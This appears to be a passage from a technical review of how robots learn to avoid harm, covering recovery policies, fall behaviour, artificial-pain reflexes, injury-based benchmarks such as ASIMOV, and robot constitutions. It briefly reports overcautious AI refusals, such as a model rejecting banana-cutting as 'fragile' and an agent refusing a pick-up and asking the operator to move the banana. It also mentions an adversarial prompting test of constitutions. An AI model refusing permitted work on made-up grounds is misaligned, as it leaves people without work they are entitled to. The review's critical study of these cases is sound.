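| Ball on turf | 513 | 616 | 579 | 639 |

By the same calculation, Uni-O4 improved by about 15 per cent. FARL finished ahead on two of the three tasks, but it also started ahead on all three, and scores varied widely. The results suggest that FARL prevented many failures with little or no loss of performance, but they don't show that protection made the robot learn faster.

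### When the safe action is worse for the task

Li and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why protection should improve performance. It states that FARL's improvement exceeds the unprotected learner's by at least

p × δ × (1 − f)

minus a term that shrinks as f does. Here p is how often the task policy proposes a risky action, and f is how often the recovery policy fails to supply a safe one. The important quantity is δ, the amount by which safe actions are better *for the task* than risky ones. The theorem assumes that δ is greater than zero.

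This is reasonable in FailureBench. A ball that has rolled out of bounds cannot reach the goal, so avoiding the failure also helps the robot score.

A robot can often harm a person and still complete its task. Suppose the reward for a completed handover shrinks with each second it takes. If the mug arrives either way, the robot earns more by moving it close past the person's face than by going around. Then δ is negative, and protecting the person reduces performance. The assumption is therefore least reliable for harms that don't prevent the handover, such as a pinched finger or a few scalding drops.

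Even a positive δ may not be enough. Suppose a robot has one risky action worth 0 to the task and two safe ones, a slow approach worth +3 and a retreat worth −1. The safe actions average +1, so the assumption holds. But a recovery policy that always retreats replaces an action worth 0 with one worth −1, which makes the robot worse at its task. The argument holds only if the recovery policy also chooses safe actions that are at least as useful as the average one.

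A designer could make δ positive again by subtracting enough reward for each injury. But that only builds the value of safety into the score, and the robot may still deliver tea more slowly. For a robot near people, safety is usually worth the delay, and it should not depend on a proof that it won't make the robot worse at its task.

### When stopping causes harm

If the arm has pressed a hand against the armrest, stopping may leave the hand trapped. In the 1984 die-casting death, the stalled robot left the operator trapped in the same way. Brakes can make this worse, because they hold the arm in place when someone tries to push it off. The arm needs to back away, probably along the path it came by, since that was clear a moment ago. It also has to keep the mug level, because switching off the motors could spill the hot drink and scald the hand.

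A robot that lifts a patient out of bed cannot safely stop halfway. If it freezes, the patient hangs in its arms, and if it loses power and has no brakes, it may drop them. It has to lower the patient back onto the bed or finish moving them to a chair. Finishing the move may be the quickest way to reach a safe state.

Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that automation teams should define approved exit states for their robots, so that a robot responds correctly when it loses permission to continue. For the tea arm, this might mean holding the mug level away from the person, then setting it on the table if the way is clear. The right exit changes during the handover, because once the person has a firm hold on the mug, the robot should let go rather than take it back.

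### Humanoids that kneel or collapse

Cutting the power is a particularly bad way to stop a two-legged robot, because the robot needs its motors to stay upright. Digit 5, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kilograms, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *İnsan yaklaşınca irkilen robot tanıtıldı*. If its centre of mass is about 0.9 metres above the floor, a fall releases roughly 1,100 joules. A person underneath would absorb only part of that, but the total is roughly 700 times the 1.6 joules the chest absorbed in the earlier example of a robot arm at its speed limit.

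Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an earlier version of the company's robot Digit that fell over when it lost communication with a safety controller outside its body. The company learned from this and later added a safety computer inside the robot and a *category 1 stop*. As heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* explains, this stop keeps the motors powered until the robot has come to a gentle halt without falling.

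Agility Robotics presented Digit 5 in September 2026. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the robot can respond to people by "autonomously avoiding, stopping or assuming a seated position". In a promotional video, it drops to its knees when someone comes around a corner. *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti* (TecnoAndroid) reports that the robot moves aside or waits when a person is further away and can crouch when they come very close.

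Kneeling lowers the robot's centre of mass, and halving that height roughly halves the energy of a fall. But the robot has to detect the person and get down in time. If someone walking at 1.5 metres per second comes around a corner two metres away, the robot has little more than a second to do both. A large machine that suddenly drops to its knees may also startle people.

These are the company's own claims, presented in a promotional video rather than tested independently. An Agility representative says in McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker* that the company has "solved" the problem of working safely near people. But shortly before presenting Digit 5, Agility wrote that its deployed humanoids work behind barriers. Customers won't get early access to Digit 5 until 2027, so there is no record yet of its use among ordinary workers.

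The German company Neura Robotics makes an 80-kilogram humanoid called 4NE1. Its founder told The Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by Mint, that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to regain its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This should be safer than toppling at full length for someone standing a metre away, but not for a child at the robot's feet. It also seems to depend on the other joints still working, so it may not help if the whole robot loses power. Dexmate, an American company, avoids the problem by putting its robot on a heavy wheeled base.

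*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that researchers are actively studying control methods for falls and hardware failures, but that safety standards lag behind the technology. Until there is an agreed test, buyers have little basis for comparing how robots respond to these events, such as by kneeling or collapsing.

### Switching back and forth

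Recovery RL and FARL choose again at every step which policy controls the robot, which can make it move back and forth. The task policy moves the mug forward until the risk passes the threshold. The recovery policy pulls it back, the risk drops, and the task policy moves it forward again. Relabelling may gradually teach the task policy to propose a different action, but the person in the chair is still exposed to the repeated motion while it learns.

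Moving back and forth is itself a hazard when a robot is holding a full mug. Tea in a mug 8 centimetres wide sloshes about three and a half times a second. An arm that changes direction at close to that rate can build up the wave until the tea spills, even when each movement is small.

Engineers often prevent this kind of switching with two thresholds. The arm might start recovery at a risk of 0.65 but return to the task only once the risk is below 0.4. They can also set a minimum time for each recovery. Both make the movement steadier, but a minimum time can keep the robot in a recovery that has become dangerous, for instance if the person leans into its path. The critic therefore has to keep estimating the risk during recovery. Neither Thananjeyan and colleagues nor Li and colleagues test these remedies.

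### When the recovery policy is lost too

A robot may need recovery most in a situation it has never seen, which is also where a learned recovery policy is least reliable. SEVI switches to its recovery policy when its critic is too uncertain. But where the critic has no relevant data, the recovery policy may well have none either, and its actions would then also be guesses.

In Recovery RL, an error in the critic can cause mistakes in both parts of the system. The recovery policy tries to choose the action with the lowest estimated risk, so it tends to choose dangerous actions that the critic wrongly rates as safe. The version that planned ahead did much better in the block tasks, and Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning compensates for some of the critic's errors.

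FARL's recovery policy imitates demonstrations, so it doesn't inherit those errors. But it is trained only on the near-failures that somebody demonstrated. Li and colleagues also stop training it and the world model when practice begins, because they have so little failure data. The task policy keeps changing, however, and may take the robot into situations that neither was trained on. Their theorem assumes that the recovery policy almost always supplies a safe action in *any* state, which an hour of demonstrations cannot establish.

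In both methods, the recovery action goes to the motors without being checked for risk. It would be safer to check this action too, and to have a simple engineered response ready if it fails. The tea arm could stop advancing, keep the mug level and call for help. This wouldn't free a trapped hand, so the robot would still need a way to detect that it is pressing on someone.

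## Artificial pain and reflexes after contact

A robot arm that has trapped someone's hand against an armrest has to detect the contact, judge how serious it is and move to free the hand. Some researchers model this response on the way pain protects people. *Artificial pain* is a signal, computed from a robot's sensor readings, that marks a contact as damaging or nearly so.

An artificial pain signal does not imply that the robot feels anything. In people, nerve endings signal possible tissue damage, a process called *nociception*, and the brain may then produce an unpleasant experience. Despite its title, *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain* (Kuehn and Haddadin, 2016) models the nerve signals but not the experience.

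Artificial pain also differs from a penalty in reinforcement learning, which is used only during training. A pain signal reaches the controller while the robot is working, so it can change a movement under way. The same sensor reading can serve as both a pain signal and a training penalty.

### Detecting the contact in time

A robot without skin can infer a touch from its joints. The controller calculates the torque that the current movement should need and treats the remainder as an outside push:

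τ_ext = τ − [M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q)]

Here τ is the torque at the joints and q is their angles. The terms in brackets are the torque that accelerates the arm, the torque that offsets the forces moving joints exert on each other, and the torque that holds up the arm's weight. An error in this model looks like a touch to the controller. For example, if the controller doesn't know that the gripper holds a 600-gram mug of tea, it registers the mug's weight as a steady push of about 6 newtons (N).

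*Safe Robot Reflexes*, by Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues, sets the detection threshold on a Franka arm at 10 N of force or 3 newton-metres of torque to avoid false alarms. The paper adds that joint sensors alone have trouble distinguishing the forces of a task from those of a collision. This is a problem in a handover, because the person has to pull on the mug to take it.

Tactile skin shows more directly which part of the robot made contact. In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) covered an industrial arm, the UR10e, with ten pads that each measure the air pressure inside a closed shell. The controller can identify which pad someone touched, but not where on the pad. It also can't reliably convert the pressure into a force, because the reading also depends on the contact area and the robot's speed.

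Fast detection matters most when the person can't move away. With the hand stiffness given earlier, 75 N per millimetre, the force on a trapped hand rises from 10 N to the clamping limit of 140 N as the arm advances 1.7 millimetres. An arm moving steadily at 0.25 metres per second covers that distance in 7 milliseconds. Vorndamme and colleagues run their controller 1,000 times a second, which leaves about seven cycles to react. The skin pads send only about 25 readings a second, so 40 milliseconds may pass before the controller receives a reading of the touch, and the arm moves a centimetre in that time. The padding still softens the impact, but the arm would have to move more slowly for the reflex to help.

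### Kuehn and Haddadin's artificial nervous system

Kuehn and Haddadin start with an imaginary three-layer skin 2 centimetres thick. Its artificial neurons fire in pulses when something presses on them, and a deeper dent sets off more of them. The program derives four signals from the pulses: how deep the object has pressed, how fast it is moving inward, how much stress it causes, and how often contact has recurred. It then uses the stress signal to assign the contact to one of four classes.

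| Pain class | Contact | Reaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | No contact or a soft one | Carry on and compensate for the push |
| Light | Could damage the robot or stop the task | Retreat smoothly, then return |
| Moderate | Strong collision | Retreat faster and further, then return |
| Severe | May have damaged the robot | Give up the task, support only the arm's own weight and damp its movement |

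In the first three classes, each joint behaves like a spring that pulls towards a target position:

τ = K(q_d − q) + τ_push + damping + gravity compensation

K is the stiffness, q_d is the target angle and q is the actual angle. Stress moves the target angle away from the contact, repeated contacts raise the stiffness, and a deep or fast dent increases τ_push, an extra torque away from the object. For example, with a stiffness of 500 newton-metres per radian, moving the target by 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) adds 25 newton-metres of torque. After the contact ends, the values gradually return to normal, taking longer after more severe pain.

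A stiffer arm pulls harder towards its new target. This helps it move away from whatever touched it, but could also increase the force on anyone in its way.

Kuehn and Haddadin first simulated a robot with one axis, struck by a 4.5 kg object at 0.5 metres per second, to show how the settings affect its reaction. They then mounted a fingertip sensor on a real KUKA arm, and a person pressed it with a finger. The arm retreated farther under moderate pain than under light pain. Under severe pain it went passive and could not resume its task without human help. The researchers did not measure whether these reactions reduced the force on a person.

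They also gave the arm a reflex to heat. When the sensor lightly touched a plastic cup of freshly boiled water, the arm turned every joint by 5 degrees and waited four seconds. This reflex would be a problem on the tea arm. If the gripper had such a sensor, picking up the hot mug could trigger the reflex and make the arm retreat while still holding it.

### Choosing a reflex to suit the contact

Kuehn and Haddadin's robot chooses its reaction mainly by how hard the contact is. Vorndamme and colleagues argue that the right reaction also depends on the context. Their system takes into account the task, the object in the gripper, what the arm has hit and whether it is trapped, the person's situation, and any dangerous objects nearby. In one of their examples, the robot has to keep a cup of hot coffee upright whatever else it does.

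They sort the possible reactions by what happens to the task:

- A *task-preserving* reflex keeps to the planned path but changes the timing, for instance by slowing down.
- A *task-relaxing* reflex gives way in some directions and continues the task in others. The elbow might yield while the mug stays where it is.
- A *task-abandoning* reflex brakes, lets the person push the arm freely, or pulls back.

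As in the crash tests described earlier, none of these responses can reduce the first peak of force much. They affect the continued force after the first impact, which causes most real injuries, and deaths in particular, according to Vorndamme and colleagues. The 1984 die-casting death fits this description.

They tested ten reflexes that make the Franka arm abandon its task. In one test, the arm came down at about 0.23 metres per second on a device that imitates a human hand. In another, the arm moved up into a fixed obstacle with the device underneath, to see whether the reflex would drive the arm down onto the device. Six of the ten reflexes show the main differences.

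| Reflex | What the arm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Holds the position where it detected contact | One of the two best, but can keep a hand trapped |
| Zero-g | Supports its own weight and otherwise yields | One of the two best |
| Super-zero-g | Yields as if it were lighter than it is | Let a held object tilt too far |
| Hybrid | Yields in position but keeps its orientation | Kept a held object almost level |
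| Admittance | Moves away at a speed proportional to the push | Far too fast, until the arm's own limits halted it |
| Cartesian retraction | Moves 9 centimetres away from the contact | Hit the second "hand", but below the force limits |

Stopping seems right if the tea arm bumps a forearm that is free to move. If the arm has trapped a hand, the hybrid reflex looks better, because the person can push the arm off without tipping the mug. A frail person may not be strong enough to push it. Retraction would free them without any effort, but the arm could hit something else.

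The tests provide little evidence about spills. The researchers set no special limit on acceleration because the container in their example task held screws. The hybrid reflex produced a higher peak angular acceleration than super-zero-g because it had to counter the twist from the collision. That acceleration may be enough to slosh tea out of a mug, even if the mug stays nearly level.

The method also assumes that the robot knows whether a hand is trapped and whether the person meant to touch it. Engineers can sometimes ensure this through the workspace layout, for example with a barrier that makes trapping impossible. They have no such guarantee around an armchair in a living room. If the robot mistook a trapped hand for a free one, it would choose the stop reflex and hold the hand in place.

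### Pain signals as a guide to learning

A reflex alone doesn't change how a robot behaves next time. *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* (Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, 2017) tested whether a pain-like signal helps a robot learn, and whether it works better as an extra input or as a penalty.

Researchers simulated an arm with two joints that learned to bring its hand within 10 millimetres of a target. The "pain" signal rose as a joint neared the end of its range and did not depend on contact. One version learned from reward alone. The others also received the pain signal as an input, a penalty, or both.

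The penalty made learning worse than reward alone. It increased the positioning error accumulated over training by 44 per cent. The arm also spent more time near its joint limits, so the total pain signal during learning rose by about 50 per cent. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues suspect that adding reward and penalty together loses information. For example, a reward of 100 with a penalty of 90 gives the same total as a reward of 10 with no penalty.

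The benefit of the input is much less certain. The input lowered the final positioning error by 31 per cent compared with reward alone, but a difference that large would arise about 15 per cent of the time even if the input had no effect.

The result for penalties may not apply to other methods either. The algorithm used in the study only moves the policy towards actions that turned out better than expected, never away from worse ones, so a penalty cannot directly teach the policy what to avoid. In the USB experiments described earlier, which used a different algorithm, a penalty reduced unsafe events by about a quarter.

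Pain can also act as a warning. According to Babayeva and colleagues, Feng and Zeng (2022) modeled both actual and anticipated damage to a robot and evaluated the model in two tasks on real robots. The model is a spiking neural network, whose units exchange brief pulses, like Kuehn and Haddadin's artificial neurons. Adding anticipation is important for learning because it lets a robot react to the signs that preceded an earlier bad contact before another one happens.

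### Remembering what hurt

Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, asks what a robot gains from remembering pain when it has only one body and can't wear it out to learn its limits. The policy's weights stay fixed throughout its working life. What changes is a small memory with two numbers for each activity j: an estimate of what it yields, ŷ_j, and the "felt" cost of doing it, ĉ_j. The robot then divides its time among the activities, with shares a_j, to maximise

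Σ a_j ŷ_j, subject to Σ a_j ĉ_j ≤ τ

where τ here is a ceiling on the total felt cost. An activity the robot has never tried starts with a cost of zero. A robot without memory resets the costs to zero once it stops an activity, so it soon goes back to the work that hurt it.

Suppose handing over the mug low is worth 10 and handing it over high is worth 8. The arm keeps knocking its wrist on the armrest during low handovers, which gives them a pain score of 0.6, and the ceiling on average pain is 0.3. The arm can then make at most half its handovers low. It will make the rest high because it counts the untried route as painless, even if that route passes close to the person's face. Maass proves that, in general, when the ceiling forces such a robot to change what it does, it switches to the activity with the highest reward among those whose pain it doesn't know.

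Maass tested the idea in four simulated worlds, one about a floor layer's knee and three about machines.

| Simulated world | No pain signal | Signal, no lasting memory | Signal and memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor layer, age at end of career | 55.2 | 56.2 | 59.6 |
| Care robot, months in service | 52 | 323 | 289 |
| Rover, months in service | 120 | 316 | 318 |
| Fleet of machines, months in service | 75 | 76 | 100 (end of simulation) |

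Memory brought most of the gain for the floor layer, who without it went back to heavy work 6.6 times in a career. It also mattered a lot in the fleet, where each machine had a hidden weakness for one type of work. On the care robot, memory shortened service by 34 months. This robot could already calculate the load of every activity from its motor signals, so remembering past pain added nothing useful.

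Of the four, the care robot comes closest to a machine that touches people, because its job is to lift patients. But the study measured wear, service life and output, not injuries to patients. A robot that limits wear on its own joints might learn to choose lighter patients, or a lifting posture that is easier on its motors but worse for the patient.

### Reflexes that feel safe

Babayeva and colleagues tested how people perceive a robot's withdrawal. Their controller turns the pressure on a pad into a "pain gain" between 0 and 1. The gain stays at 0 up to 6 hectopascals and reaches 1 at 20. They compared three reflexes:

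- The *uniform* reflex makes the same movement wherever and however hard someone touches the arm. It turns the four joints by 20, 35, 73 and 36.5 degrees.
- The *location-dependent* reflex imitates human withdrawal. The pain gain and the place of contact determine how far each joint turns.
- The *Cartesian* reflex moves the touched pad directly away from the contact for half a second, at a speed proportional to the gain.

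Fifteen people aged 20 to 51 took part, and nine had never dealt with a robot arm. While the arm traced a figure of eight, they touched whichever pad turned red, using one finger and varying the pressure. Everyone tried all three reflexes for about five minutes each, and the researchers varied the order.

The uniform reflex, which the researchers included as a simple baseline, did best on most measures. Participants rated it more likeable and more human-like than the Cartesian reflex. When they had to choose which reflex felt safest, it won by seven votes. Their comments suggest they liked that it was predictable. But a separate questionnaire on perceived safety showed almost no difference between the three reflexes, so the vote is weaker evidence than it looks.

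Participants voted the Cartesian reflex the most appropriate reaction by a single vote, although some found it abrupt. It was also the only reflex that always moved the touched pad away from the contact. In some postures, the other two, including the one that felt safest, could move the pad towards the person's finger. Participants noticed that the location-dependent reflex sometimes brought one part of the arm closer while another withdrew.

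The study did not measure contact forces. Its participants also expected the robot to react, because their task was to provoke it. A seated person who brushes the tea arm by accident would get no such warning before the elbow swung through 73 degrees with the arm holding a full mug.

### Does a robot that protects itself protect people?

In an interview reported by Ackerman in *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain*, Kuehn argues that a robot that avoids damage will also be safer for the people around it, because undetected damage can lead to accidents. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues note that a collision may leave the robot's shell rough or sharp, and that a lasting pain signal could alert people to the damage.

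A robot with damaged artificial skin may miss a touch. In *Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin*, Fukagawa and Matsumoto (2026) trained a network on 300 recordings of ordinary touches so that it would recognise departures from them. It scores touch, pain and damage separately and checks for damage only after a pain signal. It raised no false alarms under strong but harmless contact. But overall it gave damaged skin a higher score than intact skin only about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, so it is not yet reliable enough for a robot that touches people.

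In a collision, the robot and the person push on each other with equal force, so a reflex that ends hard contact protects both. But a metal gripper can probably withstand a squeeze that would break a finger, so a robot that retreats only when its own parts are in danger would react far too late. The robot's pain threshold has to be based on what the person can tolerate. Even then, a pain signal based on force does not detect scalds.

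The two aims can also conflict. A robot that withdraws from one contact may hit someone else, as the arm did when it retracted onto the second "hand". A falling humanoid could put out an arm to slow itself, breaking the arm but landing more gently on a person underneath. A robot that protects itself might keep the arm tucked in. An outstretched arm could also hit someone standing nearby. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues describe fall reflexes for the humanoid iCub that protect its head and torso and reduce overall damage to the robot, but those goals don't include protecting a person underneath.

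Avoiding contact too much can also be dangerous. Fukagawa and Matsumoto argue that robots will avoid contact excessively if their skins treat any strong stimulus as damage, although they did not test this on a working robot. For example, a tea-serving arm that avoids such contact after one painful tug on its gripper might let go of the mug before the person has a firm hold, spilling tea in their lap.

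Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues describe an earlier robot that avoided the site of a collision until its modelled pain faded. If the pain fades too soon, a robot repeats the mistake, but if it lasts too long, the robot may stay away from a person who needs help.

Designers could reduce these conflicts by using separate signals for damage to the robot and injury to the person, and giving priority to the injury signal. The tea arm would then scrape its wrist along the chair if the only alternative was to swing the mug across someone's lap. But the arm's skin can't supply the injury signal alone, because that signal also depends on where the person is and what the arm is holding.

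## Written rules and danger recognition drawn from injury reports

To recognise that a four-year-old reaching for a hot mug is in danger, a robot needs general knowledge of how people get hurt, which the sensors in its skin can't provide. Most of this knowledge comes from accidents that involved no robot. Foundation models have learned some of it from the text and images in their training data. Researchers now use hospital records to test how much of it the models have learned, and also give them written rules to follow.

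### From a hospital record to a test question

The National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS) collects records from a sample of about 100 US hospitals with 24-hour emergency departments. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put the total at about 500,000 injuries a year, with data going back to 2001. Each record contains a diagnosis, details such as the patient's age and sex, and an *injury narrative*, a short account of what happened. In one narrative, a 19-year-old man "grabbed flat iron that was hot". In another, a mother gave her ten-year-old daughter a teaspoon of synthetic dye by mistake.

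Narratives this short rarely include how fast anything moved or what happened in the seconds before the injury. Like the counts of robot accidents, they also can't show how likely a handover is to end in a scald, because the database leaves out cups of tea that caused no injury.

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a language model to turn 338,265 injury cases from 2023 into questions for a test called ASIMOV. The model wrote each scene from the point of view of the injured person or someone nearby, then added actions that would make the injury more or less likely. In one scene, a man is slicing carrots on a mandoline, and the action is forgetting to use the guard.

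A second version, ASIMOV-2.0, followed in September 2025. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describe how a narrative becomes a question:

1. A generator model reads the narrative and diagnosis, then writes a short scene and a candidate action for a robot or other assistant.
2. A critic model checks that the scene is clear and close to the record, and that the action isn't obviously safe or reckless. The generator revises its text until the quality is high enough.
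3. Five people answer four multiple-choice questions: which injury is most likely, how severe it would be, how the action changes the risk, and how severe the likely injury would be after the action.
4. The researchers discard scenes on which the raters disagreed too much.

In one example, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the candidate action is to tell the grandmother immediately. A record of an 82-year-old who spilled tea on her lap might similarly become a scene in which a woman with shaking hands asks for her mug, and the candidate action might be to hand her a full one.

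Discarding disputed scenes gives the test clearer answers, but it probably makes the test easier than real life, where a robot can't skip situations that people would disagree about.

### What models recognised in September 2025

Jindal and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The results are a year old, and all three companies have since released newer models.

| Material | Task | Result |
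|---|---|---|
| 319 text scenes | Name the most likely injury | Three largest models averaged 92.3% |
| The same scenes | Judge how an action changes the risk | Best model 74% |
| The same scenes | Judge the severity after the action | Best model 66% |
| 287 videos | Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | Best model 0.75 seconds off on average |
| 164 images | Point only to objects that meet a stated constraint | Models broke the constraint in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

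The models were better at naming a danger than at judging what an action would do about it, although a robot needs the second skill more. Even the 74 per cent is a poor measure of how often a model would approve a harmful action. Raters judged that only 41 of the 319 actions increased the risk, so a model could get all 41 wrong and still score 87 per cent.

The models were less accurate at recognising risks in video than in text. The gap was 27 per cent for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 per cent for GPT-5, but smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have had an advantage because Google's own models produced the scenes and the videos. The text includes the important fact, such as the pill in the child's mouth, but a model given a video has to detect it. A robot has to work from its cameras, so the 92.3 per cent probably overstates how well it would recognise risks in a room.

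Smaller, faster models generally did worse, which matters because a robot needs quick answers and may have to run the model on its own computer. GPT-5 mini scored 20 per cent lower than GPT-5 at naming the injury. The even smaller GPT-5 nano scored only 5 per cent lower, so size can't be the whole explanation. In the image tasks, small models improved when they had more time to reason, but this reduced their speed advantage.

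The best model's average timing error of 0.75 seconds is large for a robot near a person, because an arm moving at 0.25 metres per second covers about 19 centimetres in that time. Stopping half a second late is worse than stopping half a second early, because a late stop hurts the person and an early one may only delay the tea.

### Generated videos and real accidents

Veo 3, Google's video generator, produced these clips of 5 to 10 seconds from descriptions based on the hospital records. No camera recorded the original accidents, and the records don't describe how each one unfolded, so the timing in the clips is invented. The "last moment" to intervene in a clip may therefore differ from the last moment in the original accident.

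The researchers removed clips that looked unreal or broke the laws of physics, but a clip that looks right can still show tea leaving a mug at the wrong angle. Only 94 of the 287 clips show a realistic injury. The other 193 show potentially confusing scenes without an injury. These clips help catch false alarms, but with so many of them, a model that always answered "no injury" would be right 67 per cent of the time on the yes-or-no question.

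Real footage would be better evidence, but Jindal and colleagues argue that waiting for robots to cause enough accidents would mean enormous harm to people. Generated clips seem a reasonable way to find out what a model overlooks, but they are much weaker evidence that a robot would step in at the right time.

### Training a model to respect its limits

The image tasks test whether a model can apply a robot's limits to what it sees, rather than what it knows about injuries. Each task gives the model a limit of the robot it is supposed to control, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, and asks it to point to objects the robot may handle. Some limits concern temperature, which the model has to infer from signs such as steam or frost, though a lidded mug of hot tea may show no steam.

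Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini model for robots on 200 further examples of this kind. Each example included reasoning that listed the objects, marked each as allowed or forbidden, and gave the answer. They then used reinforcement learning to penalize the model for pointing to a forbidden object. The trained model broke fewer constraints than any major model in the comparison, and its reasoning was half as long.

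The score counts only forbidden choices, so a model could get a perfect result by pointing to nothing. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since accuracy on a separate pointing test fell by only 2 to 3 percentage points, a drop small enough to be chance. The training examples came from the same process as the test questions, so the result shows that a model can quickly learn this type of question, but not that it would stay within the same limits in a cluttered kitchen. The training examples also taught the model about a robot's limits rather than about injuries.

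### Models that act through robots in 2026

In newer tests, models must decide what to do. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) has 1,092 tasks based on single moments and 540 based on longer sequences. Among the reference models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest share of fully correct decisions, with 56.1 per cent on the single moments and 61.5 per cent on the sequences. The questions differ from those in ASIMOV-2.0, so these scores don't show whether models have improved since 2025.

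Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's newer robot model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. They also say that it stopped a humanoid when someone came close and resumed only once the area was clear. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduces another test, ASIMOV-Agentic, which measures whether a model refuses unsafe commands and asks for help when it is uncertain. But the model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), advises against relying on the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare, which would seem to rule out handing hot tea to hospital patients.

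A model can also cause a danger that it is able to identify. *LEASH* (2026) tested six 2026 models on 92 simulated tasks and 13 tasks with a physical robot. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into water, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. If asked, either model would probably say that liquid above a power strip is dangerous. While controlling a robot, the model also has to notice the strip, connect it with the milk and plan a path around the strip. *Inspect Robots* (2026) measures how often six models refuse four unsafe instructions. Tests of refusal like this one don't catch the milk mistake, because carrying milk is a reasonable request.

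*LEASH* also describes a protective system with three checks. The system reduced harmful outcomes for all six models, and four of them caused none on the physical robot. This is encouraging, but 13 tasks are too few to establish that harm is rare, and some of the harmful outcomes, such as the wet phone, were property damage rather than injury.

A model could also recognise a tipping mug but stop the arm too late. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) points out that the existing tests of timely intervention use simulations or videos and don't measure the whole delay on a real robot.

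General knowledge may also fail in specialised settings. *From bits to atoms* (2026) cites a test in which models' safety performance dropped by an average of 32 per cent in high-risk laboratory scenes. Care homes also have special dangers. A patient with a swallowing disorder may choke on thin liquids, so tea could be harmful even if it is lukewarm and the robot doesn't spill it.

### Robot constitutions

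A *robot constitution* is a list of rules in ordinary language that developers place before each request to the model. Sermanet and colleagues generated such lists automatically from pictures alone, although their test included hospital data.

The process began with ordinary photographs from homes and offices. A model proposed a dangerous change, such as adding a small child or a chainsaw, and an image generator edited the picture. The model then described possible situations, wrote good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules against the bad ones. One rule forbids the robot from pointing a running chainsaw at any living being. The program built a constitution by keeping the rules that added something new and did not create an ethical conflict.

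The program can then amend each rule automatically by having a model generate a case in which the rule gives a bad result, rewrite the rule to cover that case, and repeat the process. For example, Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, which would rule out life-saving surgery. The amended version requires the robot to minimise harm.

The researchers scored a constitution by asking Gemini 1.5 Pro whether various instructions violated it and comparing the answers with people's judgements. They also ran an "adversary" version, in which they prompted the model to swap good and bad but still obey the constitution.

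| Constitution | Length (characters) | Agreement with people, normal (%) | Agreement, adversary (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6 | 33.6 | 58.6 |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1 | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Asimov's laws, amended 10 times | 1,101 | 81.5 | 54.0 | 67.7 |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1 | 58.4 | 68.7 |
| 32 generated rules, amended 5 times | 33,776 | 86.7 | 74.6 | 80.6 |
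| 128 generated rules, amended 10 times | 297,982 | 87.7 | 80.9 | 84.3 |

The paper's headline figure of 84.3 per cent is the average of the normal and adversary versions. In normal use, the best constitution in the table improved agreement by only about 4 percentage points over no constitution. The comparison is also slightly unfair to the model without rules, which had to answer a vaguer question about whether the instruction was undesirable. The rules helped far more in the adversary version, so they may be most useful as protection against a model that someone has manipulated.

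Amendments improved the generated rules but made Asimov's laws worse. They also made the lists much longer. The best constitution is about as long as a short novel, which slows the model and makes the constitution hard to review.

On the injury questions alone, six generated rules raised agreement from 89.7 to 94.7 per cent. People had labelled only 163 actions in that part of the test, so the gain is about eight answers. Still, rules written from pictures seemed to help with accidents from hospital records.

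Rules can also conflict. One generated constitution requires the robot to get consent before any action, but also to activate emergency systems without hesitation. If a mug is tipping, a robot that asks for consent first will probably act too late. Another constitution forbids touching door handles without adult supervision. In a live test over video, the model rejected cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not fully resolve such conflicts, and they want people to review and edit every constitution before use.

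The best argument for written rules is probably that people can read and edit them. A care home could add a rule about patients who must not have thin liquids, and its staff could check the wording. But a rule such as "pass objects to humans safely" still leaves the model to determine what is safe, which is the difficult part.

### Rules an agent writes after its own mishaps

The rules described so far come from other people's injuries or from imagined scenes. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called RAX that also writes rules after its own mistakes. In RAX, a language model writes, runs and revises programs that control a robot. The model's weights stay fixed, but it keeps notes and working programs for later tasks. This is learning from harm in the third sense described at the start, although the reported mishaps involved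 equipment and furniture rather than injured people.

| Mishap | Rule for later programs |
|---|---|
| A wheeled robot turned on the spot and pushed a cabinet with the rear of its base | Check every base movement against the area the base will sweep |
| The same robot overloaded a wrist while lifting a bucket from a squat | Stand up before lifting |
| A fixed arm hit a camera with its elbow | Use only natural arm postures and keep the arm away from cameras |

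In a later task, one of these rules led the agent to refuse to pick up a banana because its forearm would have passed within about a centimetre of the camera it had hit. It asked the operator to move the banana instead.

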